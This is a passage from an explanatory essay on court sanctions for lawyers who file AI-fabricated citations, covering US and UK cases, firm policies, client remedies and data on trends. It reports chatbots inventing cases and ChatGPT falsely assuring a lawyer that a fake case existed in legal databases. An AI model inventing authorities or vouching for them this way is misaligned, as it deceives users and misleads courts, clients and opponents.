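The 1993 amendments to Rule 11 adopted Marshall's position and went further than he had asked. A court that sanctions a lawyer under the rule must now hold the firm jointly responsible, except in exceptional circumstances. The signer's duty remains personal, and a judge deciding whether lawyers acted in bad faith must still separately assess what each one knew.

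### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

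Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for a kind of "super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and it gave him a general answer without any cases. When he then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, in Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up".

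Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the resulting document under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had checked it for flow and grammar but hadn't read any of the cases, and there is no evidence that he asked Schwartz how he had found them.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but later said he had assumed the cases were unpublished or hard to get. He also looked for the full text of one of them, *Varghese*, but couldn't find it and didn't tell the court. It's unclear from his testimony whether he searched before the first filing or only before the next one.

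The judge couldn't find the cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written and attached excerpts of eight of the decisions. One decision cited itself as precedent. Another, *Varghese*, began as a claim over one man's death, turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok, and stopped without a conclusion.

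On 4 May the judge ordered LoDuca to show cause. Three weeks later Schwartz admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT. He attached screenshots in which he asked it whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case existed and was in the two main legal databases.

In June, Schwartz said that he had asked ChatGPT whether the case was real only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already strongly suspected it was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. On this account, he never relied on the answer. His first affidavit had given the impression that he checked the case and was deceived, and people often retell the exchange that way. Even if he had relied on the answer, asking a program whether its own citation is real is not an independent check.

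Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had signed and filed the document without any inquiry, even though he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law. Had he made an inquiry that was merely inadequate, he might only have been unreasonable. His lie about the vacation also counted against him. Schwartz's conduct was worse than sloppy research, which would only have been unreasonable, because he had good reason to believe that two of the cases didn't exist and avoided confirming it. He had also told the court that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research when it was practically all the research he had done, and he had changed his story about the screenshots.

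The judge imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He didn't order an apology because he thought a compelled one would be insincere. Avianca hadn't asked for its legal fees and didn't get any. The judge wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April.

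### A careless lawyer who paid nothing

Nine months later, another judge in the same court reached the opposite result. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's disbarred former personal lawyer, wanted to end his post-prison court supervision early. He looked for helpful cases with Google Bard, an AI chatbot he mistook for a powerful search engine, and sent the results to his lawyer, David Schwartz (no reported relation to the Schwartz in *Mata*). Schwartz cited three nonexistent cases from those results in a motion without looking them up.

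In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), Judge Jesse Furman called it embarrassing and negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent, for Cohen's lawyer, David Schwartz, to cite fabricated cases, but he imposed no sanctions. Because Furman had raised the matter himself, he could sanction them only if he found bad faith, and he didn't. Schwartz had believed the citations came from another lawyer who was helping Cohen, and Cohen had believed they were real.

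This is hard to reconcile with *Mata*, where LoDuca also trusted a colleague and read none of the cases. The outcomes probably differed because LoDuca ignored an opponent's warning and two court orders and then lied about a vacation, whereas nobody had warned Cohen's lawyer before he filed. But Castel had treated LoDuca's first signature, made without any inquiry, as bad faith in itself. If Furman had applied that reasoning strictly, he might well have imposed a monetary sanction on Cohen's lawyer.

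*Cohen* also shows a gap in the full-responsibility rule as New York's federal courts apply it. Suppose the lawyer with the Friday deadline files her brief in one of those courts, the judge notices the false citation before anyone else, and she admits at once that she hadn't checked it. She plainly failed to make a reasonable inquiry, but she might not owe anything under Rule 11. The judge could still criticise her publicly, which for many lawyers would be worse than a small fine.

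### What the profession's own rules add

Lawyers also have to follow their state's rules of professional conduct, and they can lose their licence for breaking them. Most states base these rules on a model from the American Bar Association (ABA), a national organisation of lawyers. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how the model applies to lawyers' use of AI. The opinion is advisory but influential.

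According to the opinion, the duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can do and where it fails, but not to become experts in AI. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts might not have to reread them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set. The opinion is stricter about court filings. Lawyers must review the output, including the citations, and correct any errors before they submit it.

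The duty of candour forbids a lawyer to *knowingly* make a false statement to a court, or to leave her own false statement uncorrected. A lawyer who files an invented case because she didn't check it has been careless, and perhaps incompetent, but she hasn't knowingly said anything false. Once her opponent tells her that the case doesn't exist and she can't find it, she does know, and each day she leaves it in the record is a new and more serious breach. Rule 11 works similarly, because "later advocating" a paper counts as presenting it again.

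The third duty is supervision. Under the opinion, lawyers who run a firm must set clear policies on AI, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that their staff follow those policies and receive training.

States have since taken somewhat different approaches. The Texas bar's ethics committee largely followed the ABA in Opinion 705 (2025), telling lawyers to verify what AI produces but adding no certification requirement. In January 2026, the California Senate passed SB 574, a bill that would forbid lawyers to file a citation that the responsible lawyer hasn't personally read and verified. Florida requires signers to vouch for the authorities they cite.

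The California bill regulates what the lawyer does, and the Florida rule regulates what she files. A lawyer who looks up all thirty cases in a database that contains a fake one would probably have complied with the California bill, but her certificate in Florida would be false. A lawyer who reads nothing but happens to cite only real cases would violate the California bill and comply with this part of the Florida rule. California's approach fits better with the idea that people should answer for what they could have prevented. Florida's is much easier to enforce, because a judge can look up a case in a minute but can't easily find out whether a lawyer read it.

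### Evasion costs more than the error

Rule 11 doesn't govern the federal appeals courts, which have their own sanction rules. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit relied on its inherent power and on an appellate rule against "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar". The Sixth Circuit used a different appellate rule in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, where two lawyers had submitted more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*.

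The appeal in *Fletcher* was itself about sanctions. A trial judge had ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 for suing without even a minimal investigation, and the lawyer's colleague Heather Hersh was trying to overturn the order. The Fifth Circuit overturned it, mainly because the lawyer should have had a better chance to defend himself. But Hersh's reply brief contained the 16 fabricated quotations, several of them about Rule 11, and five other serious misstatements.

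When the court asked for an explanation, Hersh wrote that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases and didn't mention AI. The judges did not find this credible and sent her more questions. She named several well-known free databases. The judges checked those databases' summaries of every case she had cited and found none of the false quotations. Two other sources she named were generative AI products. She admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly, and then said it had merely helped her organise her arguments and shorten her paragraphs.

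Chief Judge Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Under the Fifth Circuit's earlier decisions, a reprimand can be enough for a first, unintentional offence by a lawyer who has already apologised. Those decisions did not help Hersh, whom another judge had warned in 2025 about her diligence and candour.

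Candour reduces the penalty but doesn't always remove it. In *Brooks*, the Louisiana case, the lawyer took full responsibility and still paid $1,000. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that the Tenth Circuit sanctioned a lawyer who had admitted that ChatGPT invented seven citations in her brief and had said she didn't mean to mislead anyone. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), the lawyer pointed to his extreme remorse and proposed a $1,000 fine for himself. The trial court, which is bound by *Fletcher*, wrote that a lawyer's duty is the same whether or not he uses AI.

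The $1,000, $2,500 and $5,000 amounts are hard to compare because they come from different courts and the lawyers made different numbers of errors. The better evidence is that the judges in both *Mata* and *Fletcher* wrote that honesty would have made a difference. Evasion also adds to the harm, because the opponents and the judge have to keep looking for cases that don't exist. In *Mata* this went on for ten weeks after Avianca's lawyers first raised the problem.

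In the most severe recent outcome, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, on 24 November 2026. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she cited four nonexistent cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. When the federal judge told her to produce them or explain why she couldn't, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that included none of them. At a hearing, she offered three other cases with similar names or from different years and courts. She didn't confirm that she had used AI until the judge asked her.

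The federal court ordered Wilson to pay $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month but hadn't paid anything by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

The bar association's complaint covered five client matters, so the suspension doesn't show what penalty four fake citations would bring on their own. In one of the matters, a dispute over a roof, her former clients had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. She owed more than $647,000 in all, and the AI penalty was only about 1% of that. Still, the court treated her dishonesty about the citations as one of the grounds for suspending her, and the disciplinary board found violations in the AI matter that included knowingly disobeying a court order.

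### England, and a case that nobody can trace

English courts have no equivalent of Rule 11, but judges can directly enforce the duties that lawyers owe to the court. The leading decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a housing dispute in which a very junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, her side dismissed the request and treated the errors as cosmetic. Another judge had already ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay part of the council's costs.

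Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the High Court's judgment in June 2025, said that a court can publicly criticise a lawyer, make them pay costs, refer them to their regulator, start contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, refer them to the police. The barrister denied using AI to find the cases. Sharp rejected her explanation and concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used generative AI and then denied it. Either would justify contempt proceedings, but the court referred her to the regulator instead, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision.

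English judges can thus impose harsher penalties than a Rule 11 fine, but they have been reluctant to use the harshest. The problem has continued, and by October 2026 the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases.

Some of the cases involve the state's lawyers. In July 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, admitted that it had put AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reports that there were two. Someone noticed the errors before the hearing, and the judge said they had no effect on the judgment.

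Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reported a second, stranger case in November. A senior Crown prosecutor's record of her decision to continue prosecuting a child referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*, which everyone now agrees does not exist. The prosecutor said that the citation was an error and that she had meant a real decision from 2009. The child's lawyers replied that the principles she relied on weren't in that decision either.

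The judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but held that it made no difference, because the principles in the record were neither wrong in law nor contrary to official guidance. The earlier distinction between a false citation and a false legal argument helped the prosecutor here. The judges didn't indicate that they would take any action against her, perhaps because they were reviewing whether a decision was lawful rather than holding a hearing about her conduct.

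The judges also didn't explain how *R v J* got into the record, so the case doesn't establish that AI was involved. But an invented case could easily reach a lawyer who never decided to use AI. Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above the ordinary results, and a busy lawyer might copy a case name from it as she would from any other web page, without knowing that she was adopting AI output.

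Rules that depend on disclosure would fail when a lawyer doesn't know that a citation came from AI. The Fifth Circuit once considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its text. Under such a rule, the lawyer would certify in good faith that she had used none, and the certificate would be false. A duty to look up every case before citing it would still catch the error, because it doesn't depend on her knowing where the citation came from.

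## Who answers when several people pass on the same AI text?

A false citation often passes through several people before it reaches a judge. One lawyer gets it from an AI tool, a second puts it in a draft, a third signs the brief, and a fourth may add their name because the court requires a local lawyer. Under the full-responsibility rule, each person who adopts the brief answers for all of it, which should give each of them a reason to check it. Several court orders from 2025 and 2026 describe in detail what the people in such chains did.

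### An outline that moved between two firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, the law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented Jacqueline Lacey. In April 2025 they had to submit a ten-page brief to the court about documents that State Farm wanted to withhold as privileged. Trent Copeland, a lawyer at Ellis George, used several AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers wrote the brief from it. They didn't know that he had used AI for the research, and they didn't ask. Nobody at either firm checked the citations.

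Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed by the court to handle such disputes, read the brief and couldn't confirm two of the authorities. He emailed the lawyers, and later that day K&L Gates sent him a new version without those two citations and thanked him for catching them. The new version still contained about half a dozen other AI errors.

In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), Wilner found that the lawyers' collective conduct was tantamount to bad faith. He thought the second version was perhaps the worst part, because by then they knew something was wrong. Still, he called the affair a "collective debacle" and sanctioned no individual. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, and State Farm could collect all of it from either one. Most of this repaid State Farm for Wilner's fees, and only $5,000 went towards its legal costs of nearly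 $25,000.

Lacey paid none of this, but Wilner struck her briefs and refused everything she had asked for in the dispute over whether the documents were privileged, although he wrote that she was clearly not at fault. He reasoned that lawyers would stop filing fake law if it made their clients lose. The sanction was therefore meant to deter lawyers partly by hurting Lacey, the only person on her side who couldn't have prevented the error.

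### A supervisor's additions

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, the false citations came from a supervisor. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing the former head of Alabama's prison system. William Cranford, a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow, drafted two motions for the defence and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions.

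A third lawyer, William Lunsford, led the practice group. His name was in the signature block of both motions, but he never read the first. He skimmed the second on a Sunday night and approved it within about fifteen minutes. Johnson's lawyers found five false citations.

Reeves told the judge, Anna Manasco, that he was the one responsible and hoped she wouldn't punish his colleagues. She reprimanded all three publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. She also made them send her order to their clients, opponents and the judge in every case they were working on. She imposed no fine, because she thought a fine was too weak, and she awarded nothing to the lawyers who had found the fakes.

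This kind of responsibility doesn't shrink when somebody else accepts it. Reeves took all the blame, but Cranford had still signed without looking. Manasco wrote that any spot check would have exposed the problem.

Manasco released two other lawyers whose names appeared on the motions. Daniel Chism had received drafts by email but had no part in the work, and nothing suggested that he had let anyone use his signature. Cranford had added Lynette Potter's name by mistake. So a lawyer's name on a motion wasn't enough in itself, but Lunsford had also allowed Cranford to use his name and was in charge of the team. She also cited *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, in which a court sanctioned lawyers who had never been sent the motions but had let a colleague sign for them.

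### Firms with good policies

Manasco did not sanction Butler Snow itself. A firm normally shares responsibility when one of its lawyers violates Rule 11, but that rule doesn't cover motions about the exchange of evidence, like the two in this case. She had to use the court's inherent power instead, so she considered whether the firm's own conduct came close to bad faith and decided that it didn't. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023, and it required them to get written permission before using AI for research and to check the results fully. Reeves admitted that he had ignored this policy.

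A Delaware judge reached the same result in November 2026, in a case where the Court of Chancery's version of Rule 11 did apply. Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, had signed a brief containing fabricated quotations and legal propositions. The day after the other side pointed them out, he filed a corrected version. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, Will (2026) found that it merely removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the cases. Rollo attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. Vice Chancellor Will replied that a lawyer can't fulfill his duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". She ordered both Rollo and the firm to explain themselves.

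According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, an article on a blog about AI failures, Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was testing an AI search tool that the firm hadn't approved for general use. He used it to draft and condense arguments, gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. Will ordered him to pay the court $2,500 out of his own pocket. She didn't send him for more training, because he had already taken several courses on the subject and led the firm's own.

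Will found that the firm's policy and training amounted to the exceptional circumstances needed to spare it. The policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed the training before Rollo filed the brief.

There is something to be said for this. If a firm pays the same whether or not it trains its staff, a sanction gives it no credit for trying. But in both cases the person who ignored the policy was a senior lawyer who knew it well. If a written policy and a record of training are enough, a firm has a good reason to produce them and a weaker reason to find out whether its partners do what they say. Justice Marshall's argument in 1989 was that a firm that shares the penalty will monitor its lawyers, and neither of these firms shared it. (They did have to answer for what happened. Will made Richards Layton set out its policies, how it had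 communicated them and what it planned to change.)

*Lacey* had the opposite outcome, since the firms paid and the individual lawyers didn't. The facts partly explain the difference. The error in *Lacey* arose between two firms, neither of which asked the other a simple question, whereas Reeves and Rollo had each broken a rule their firm had given them. Wilner also gave considerable weight to the individual lawyers' frankness.

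### The local lawyer

US courts usually let a lawyer from another state appear in a single case if a local lawyer, known as local counsel, vouches for them. Local counsel might do little else in the case, so it is hard to decide how much they should answer for.

Law360 reports that in the Delaware federal case mentioned earlier, the magistrate judge found all three lawyers in breach of the rules of professional conduct but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third, a local counsel who received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it, paid nothing.

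The local counsel in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, paid a lot more. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026), which reproduces much of the ruling, Ms. Couvrette's lawyer, Brigandi, had filed papers with nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations. The local counsel, Murphy, had signed Brigandi's application to appear but took no part in the briefs. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke ordered Murphy to pay 15% of the other side's $94,704.38 in costs and fees, or $14,205.66. Brigandi had to pay the rest.

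Murphy argued that nobody had told him to guarantee Brigandi's work. Clarke partly agreed, and wrote that local counsel doesn't ordinarily have to confirm the other lawyer's citations. But the court's rules required Murphy to participate meaningfully, and the court had warned him after an earlier error to help make sure the team followed its rules. By his own account, he had "serious concerns" about working with Brigandi and had decided not to withdraw until the main briefs were finished. So Murphy was penalized for not acting when he had reason to worry, rather than for the false citations themselves.

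A local lawyer who gets a brief at the last minute has a decent excuse, but a team can create that excuse by sending every brief late. The local lawyer can also still ask the court for another day or refuse to file the brief. Other courts have been less forgiving. In *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras*, a 2025 Florida case, the judge sanctioned both the lawyer who drafted a response and the local counsel who co-signed it but took no part in the drafting. Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* describes a Mississippi case in which out-of-state lawyers for both parties cited cases that don't exist, and each had a local counsel.

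The full order in the Kansas case discussed earlier shows the usual approach. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed the filings had violated Rule 11, released one of them from further sanctions, and sanctioned the other four in proportion to their role. Scaling the penalty this way makes the full-responsibility rule fairer than it sounds. But a person who signs last and does least can expect a light penalty, and so has less reason to check the text.

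People who never signed anything can also suffer. In a case with at least eight false citations, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noted that the responsible lawyer, Yen-Yi Anderson, admitted her wrongful reliance and fired her firm's junior attorney. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that one lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group. Losing the job could easily have cost the junior attorney more than either sanction.

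### What the client can recover

The court dismissed Ms. Couvrette's claims. Clients can also have to pay for their lawyers' false citations. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the *Ader* case, in which a court ordered the defendants and their lawyers to compensate the plaintiff for the delay.

A client's main remedy is to sue the lawyer for malpractice. She generally has to prove that the lawyer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her a loss, and how much she lost. An invented citation makes the breach easy to prove, especially if the lawyer has already apologised to a judge for it. Causation is much harder to prove, because the client usually has to show that she would have done better with a competent lawyer, which means proving her original case as part of the malpractice case.

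Even though Lacey's lawyers have admitted under oath that nobody checked the brief, she would still need to show two things if she sued them: that an accurate brief would have persuaded Wilner to give her the documents, and that the documents would have increased what she got from State Farm. If State Farm's claim of privilege was sound, she lost nothing she could recover damages for.

Clarke wrote that Murphy had discovered that Couvrette and Brigandi were conducting duplicate litigation without his knowledge, and that he was aware of "their untrustworthiness". A lawyer defending a malpractice claim by Couvrette would surely use that against her too.

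The amount a client recovers therefore depends on how good her case was and has little to do with how badly the lawyer behaved. Rollo's clients won their dispute despite the fabricated quotations, so they would struggle to show any loss beyond wasted fees. A client who wins a malpractice claim may still not be paid, as the case of the suspended Ohio lawyer suggests. Some firms absorb part of the cost without a lawsuit. Butler Snow promised not to charge Alabama for anything connected with the false citations, including the outside investigation that followed.

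### Opponents and judges

The opposing lawyers also read the brief, and they have good reason to look for errors in it. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations were fabricated. The court refused to award the other side anything, because its lawyers hadn't reported the fabrications and apparently learned of them only when the court raised the matter.

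The refusal to compensate the opposing side in *Noland* makes some sense. Compensation is mostly for the time people spend chasing cases that don't exist, and the opposing lawyers had spent none. It also rewards lawyers for catching fakes, as in the New York case where a judge awarded nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. But the opposing client in *Noland* still had to pay for a reply to a brief full of invented law. If the client's lawyers had a duty to look up the quotations, it's odd that only the client lost money when they didn't.

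If the opponents miss the error, the judge may adopt it. Wilner wrote in *Lacey* that the false authorities had almost ended up in a judicial order. He had found them persuasive, or at least intriguing, and it was only because he wanted to read more of them that he discovered they didn't exist.

In *Payne v. State*, a Georgia criminal case, a prosecutor's false legal authorities ended up in a court order, which a higher court vacated in 2026. Many US trial judges ask the winning side to draft the order, so a judge can adopt a lawyer's text much as a lawyer adopts a chatbot's. In a Quebec case of April 2026, a court annulled an arbitrator's award that contained the same kind of error.

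A judge who signs such an order has adopted the false text as fully as the lawyer did. But Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges, and in the United States they are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings. The remedy is to undo the decision, which corrects the law, but both parties, including the one that had nothing to do with the error, have to wait and pay for a second decision.

### Several checks, or none

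Making every signer fully responsible for a brief may give it several independent checks. But each signer may instead rely on the others, so that the brief gets fewer real checks than if one person had to do the job alone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful lawyer working alone would catch a particular false citation 80% of the time. Three equally careful lawyers whose lapses were unrelated would all miss it less than 1% of the time. But if each relaxed because of the other two and caught it only 30% of the time, all three would miss it about 34% of the time, which is worse than the 20% for one careful lawyer.

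The testimony in *Johnson* fits the second reading well. Cranford said that he didn't typically check citations that his supervisors added. Lunsford said that he hadn't reviewed the motion as closely as he would have if he had been the only reviewer, because Reeves had already been through it. In an Illinois case described in Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, a partner who had used ChatGPT was relying on other partners, who she said she knew would review her work. They did review it, but the lead lawyer was relying on the people before him and didn't think that checking the cases was part of his final review.

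This reliance had some basis. Lunsford said that in more than ten years he had never known Reeves to add a citation without validating it. Manasco was unimpressed, since Lunsford had never checked. But Butler Snow then paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from the previous two years, and it found no other fabricated ones. Trusting colleagues' citations can work well for years when the colleagues take them from real cases. It fails as soon as one of them uses a source that invents cases, and nobody else on the team can tell from the page.

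The main argument for the hopeful reading is that these cases are a badly skewed sample, because no court order results when a second signer catches a false citation before filing. We know about the clerk in *Brooks* who found invented quotations in the first draft only because the lawyer then filed a second draft that nobody checked. Second signers could be catching most false citations, and the court reports would look much the same. The orders do show that the checks would have been easy. In *Johnson*, a single search by any of the three lawyers would probably have been enough.

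Rollo had assigned the task, but assigning it helps only if the other person does it and the signer makes sure of that. After Manasco demanded an explanation in *Johnson*, Butler Snow promised to require a check of every authority before filing. At the hearing, its general counsel told her that the firm needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify what they sign, even when a senior lawyer sends it to them.

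Telling colleagues when AI has been used would also help. Cranford and Lunsford didn't know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, and the lawyers at K&L Gates didn't know where Copeland's outline came from. Wilner wrote that sending them the outline without a warning had put them in harm's way. A line at the top saying that AI had been used would have given them a reason to look up all 27 citations.

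## Have sanctions reduced fabricated citations?

Deterrence is the only purpose of a Rule 11 sanction, so a judge who sanctions a lawyer for a false citation is mostly trying to influence other lawyers. Known cases kept multiplying for three years anyway, but they seem to have started declining in 2026. Better AI models probably explain more of the decline than sanctions do, but nobody has separated the two effects, and part of the decline may not be real.

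### Where the numbers come from

Nearly everyone who writes about this problem relies on Damien Charlotin's database. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations in law. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, an ABA Journal profile, that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

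*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material and discussed the AI use in more than a passing reference. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions where AI use remained unconfirmed, which he calls a judgment call.

These criteria leave out errors that nobody notices. They usually also leave out false citations that a lawyer withdraws during Rule 11's 21-day safe harbour, because no judge rules on them. The database's coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to get.

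The database held 129 cases from 12 countries in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. It held 1,455 a year later and 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association, breaks down the US cases by year: 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. The early figures may be too low, since Charlotin had to collect those cases after the fact.

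The quarterly counts for 2026, however, have fallen. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. He also thinks the problem is smaller than the publicity suggests, telling Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

He has a point, because 2,334 cases in about three and a half years is very few compared with the millions that courts handle. But The Decoder called the early total the tip of the iceberg, and it could be right even if only a small share of briefs contain false citations.

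### Is the fall real?

Court rulings come well after the filings that prompt them. Charlotin dates *Mata* by the ruling, which came almost four months after the lawyers filed their brief. In *Iovino*, a Virginia case surveyed in law professor Rodriguez's *Harboring No Hallucinations* (2026), the decision came 11 weeks after the judge's order to show cause, which itself followed the filing. If the quarterly counts also go by the date of the ruling, as seems likely, many of the third-quarter cases began with briefs from the spring or earlier. This delay doesn't create a false decline, but it means that filings with fake citations would have started to fall earlier than the counts suggest, around the end of 2025.

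Incomplete data can create a false decline, because Charlotin may not hear of a September ruling until December. Two snapshots of his database suggest that this delay matters. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a paper on legal AI, reports that the database held 1,264 cases from 2026 on 19 October. Five weeks later, it held 1,273 from the first three quarters alone. If both counts date cases the same way, Charlotin added at least nine cases to quarters that had already ended. He probably added a few dozen, because some of the 1,264 must have been October rulings.

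The third quarter has 86 fewer cases than the first, so late additions could plausibly erase a good part of the decline, though probably not all of it. The fourth-quarter figure is the least reliable because the most recent weeks have the most cases still missing. It counts 117 cases in 54 days, a pace that would produce about 200 by the end of the year, roughly half the third-quarter count.

Judges may also be getting tired of fabricated citations. In 2023 an invented case was a novelty, and a judge might spend pages on it. A judge who now finds one in a weak brief might ignore it or mention it in a footnote, which Charlotin's criteria would exclude. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, who sanctioned a lawyer but wrote that her very busy court had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations,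 let alone surveying the case law about them. Fatigue would explain the decline only if it grew during 2026, and there's no direct evidence that it did.

A second count would help. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, now put warnings on decisions that mention invented cases. The librarian who writes for UNC Law Library set up an alert to track the Westlaw warnings, but it stopped working when Westlaw changed the wording.

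The growth in AI use makes the decline look more impressive. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022. If AI use rose while cases of fabricated citations fell, the rate of errors per AI-assisted filing must have fallen faster than the raw count. But the Stanford researchers warn that such estimates are fragile. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Complaints, which open lawsuits, also usually cite far fewer cases than briefs do.

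The errors may also be changing into a kind that courts catch less often. A 16 November 2026 headline in Texas Lawyer, a trade newspaper, suggested that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that the Fifth Circuit observed in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law. By Demir's count, 933 of the 2,203 cases in the database in October involved a real authority that didn't support the point it was cited for.

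Suppose all thirty cases in the Friday brief exist, but one held the opposite of what the brief claims. An opponent who only checks that each case exists would miss the error. Catching it requires reading the decision, which takes much longer. So if briefs began misdescribing real cases instead of citing invented ones, the database would show a decline even if just as many briefs misled the court.

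### Do models still invent citations?

Charlotin's explanation for the decline holds only if newer models invent fewer citations. The published tests on this question measure quite different things, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other.

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), which gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. Each model had been the default for free users at some point. A citation counted as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the case name didn't match the volume and page. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

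Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations in each document and choose more obscure cases. Courts had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o models. An obscure case may fit the argument better, but it's harder to check, and a lawyer is less likely to notice that she has never heard of it.

In October 2026, Demir cited Liu and colleagues' finding as a sign that the problem isn't fading with newer models, but didn't test it independently. Demir's own experiment used multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of them, it replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, to test whether a model would choose "none of these" instead. Six ordinary language models, mostly small, cheap ones on low reasoning settings, still picked a wrong answer between 38% and 86% of the time. The result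 fits the worry about subtler errors, since a quick search can miss a wrong ruling attached to a real case.

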